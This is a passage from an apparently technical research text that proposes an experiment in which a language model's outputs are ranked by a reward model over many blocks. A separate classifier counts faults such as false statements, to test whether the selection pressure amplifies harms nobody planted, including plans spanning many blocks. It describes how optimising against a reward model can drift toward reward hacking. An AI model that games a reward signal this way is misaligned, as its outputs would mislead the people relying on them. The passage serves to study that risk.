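These predictions follow from the proofs, so this stage would mainly check the program. It is not yet known where harms that nobody planted fall between the first column and the third. To find out, the experimenter could replace the trader with a language model and rank its text with a reward model. A separate classifier, not used in the ranking, would count some fault such as false statements. The experimenter would keep q fixed, increase the number of blocks, and divide the fault rate by the base model's rate at the same length, since longer answers contain more faults anyway.

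The faults arise separately in each block if the ratio stays near 1/q as the number of blocks grows, and they compound if its logarithm rises linearly. For example, if 0.1% of the base model's answers contain the fault and 0.8% do after 20 selections at q = 0.9, the rate has risen eightfold, close to the worst case of 8.2. Choosing at random from the best three of 25 whole answers has nearly the same limit, 8.3, so comparing the two methods would show whether selecting once causes fewer faults under a similar limit. The experimenter should repeat the test with a ranking that accounts for the program's own later selections, since that ranking is the most likely to favor a plan that spans many blocks.
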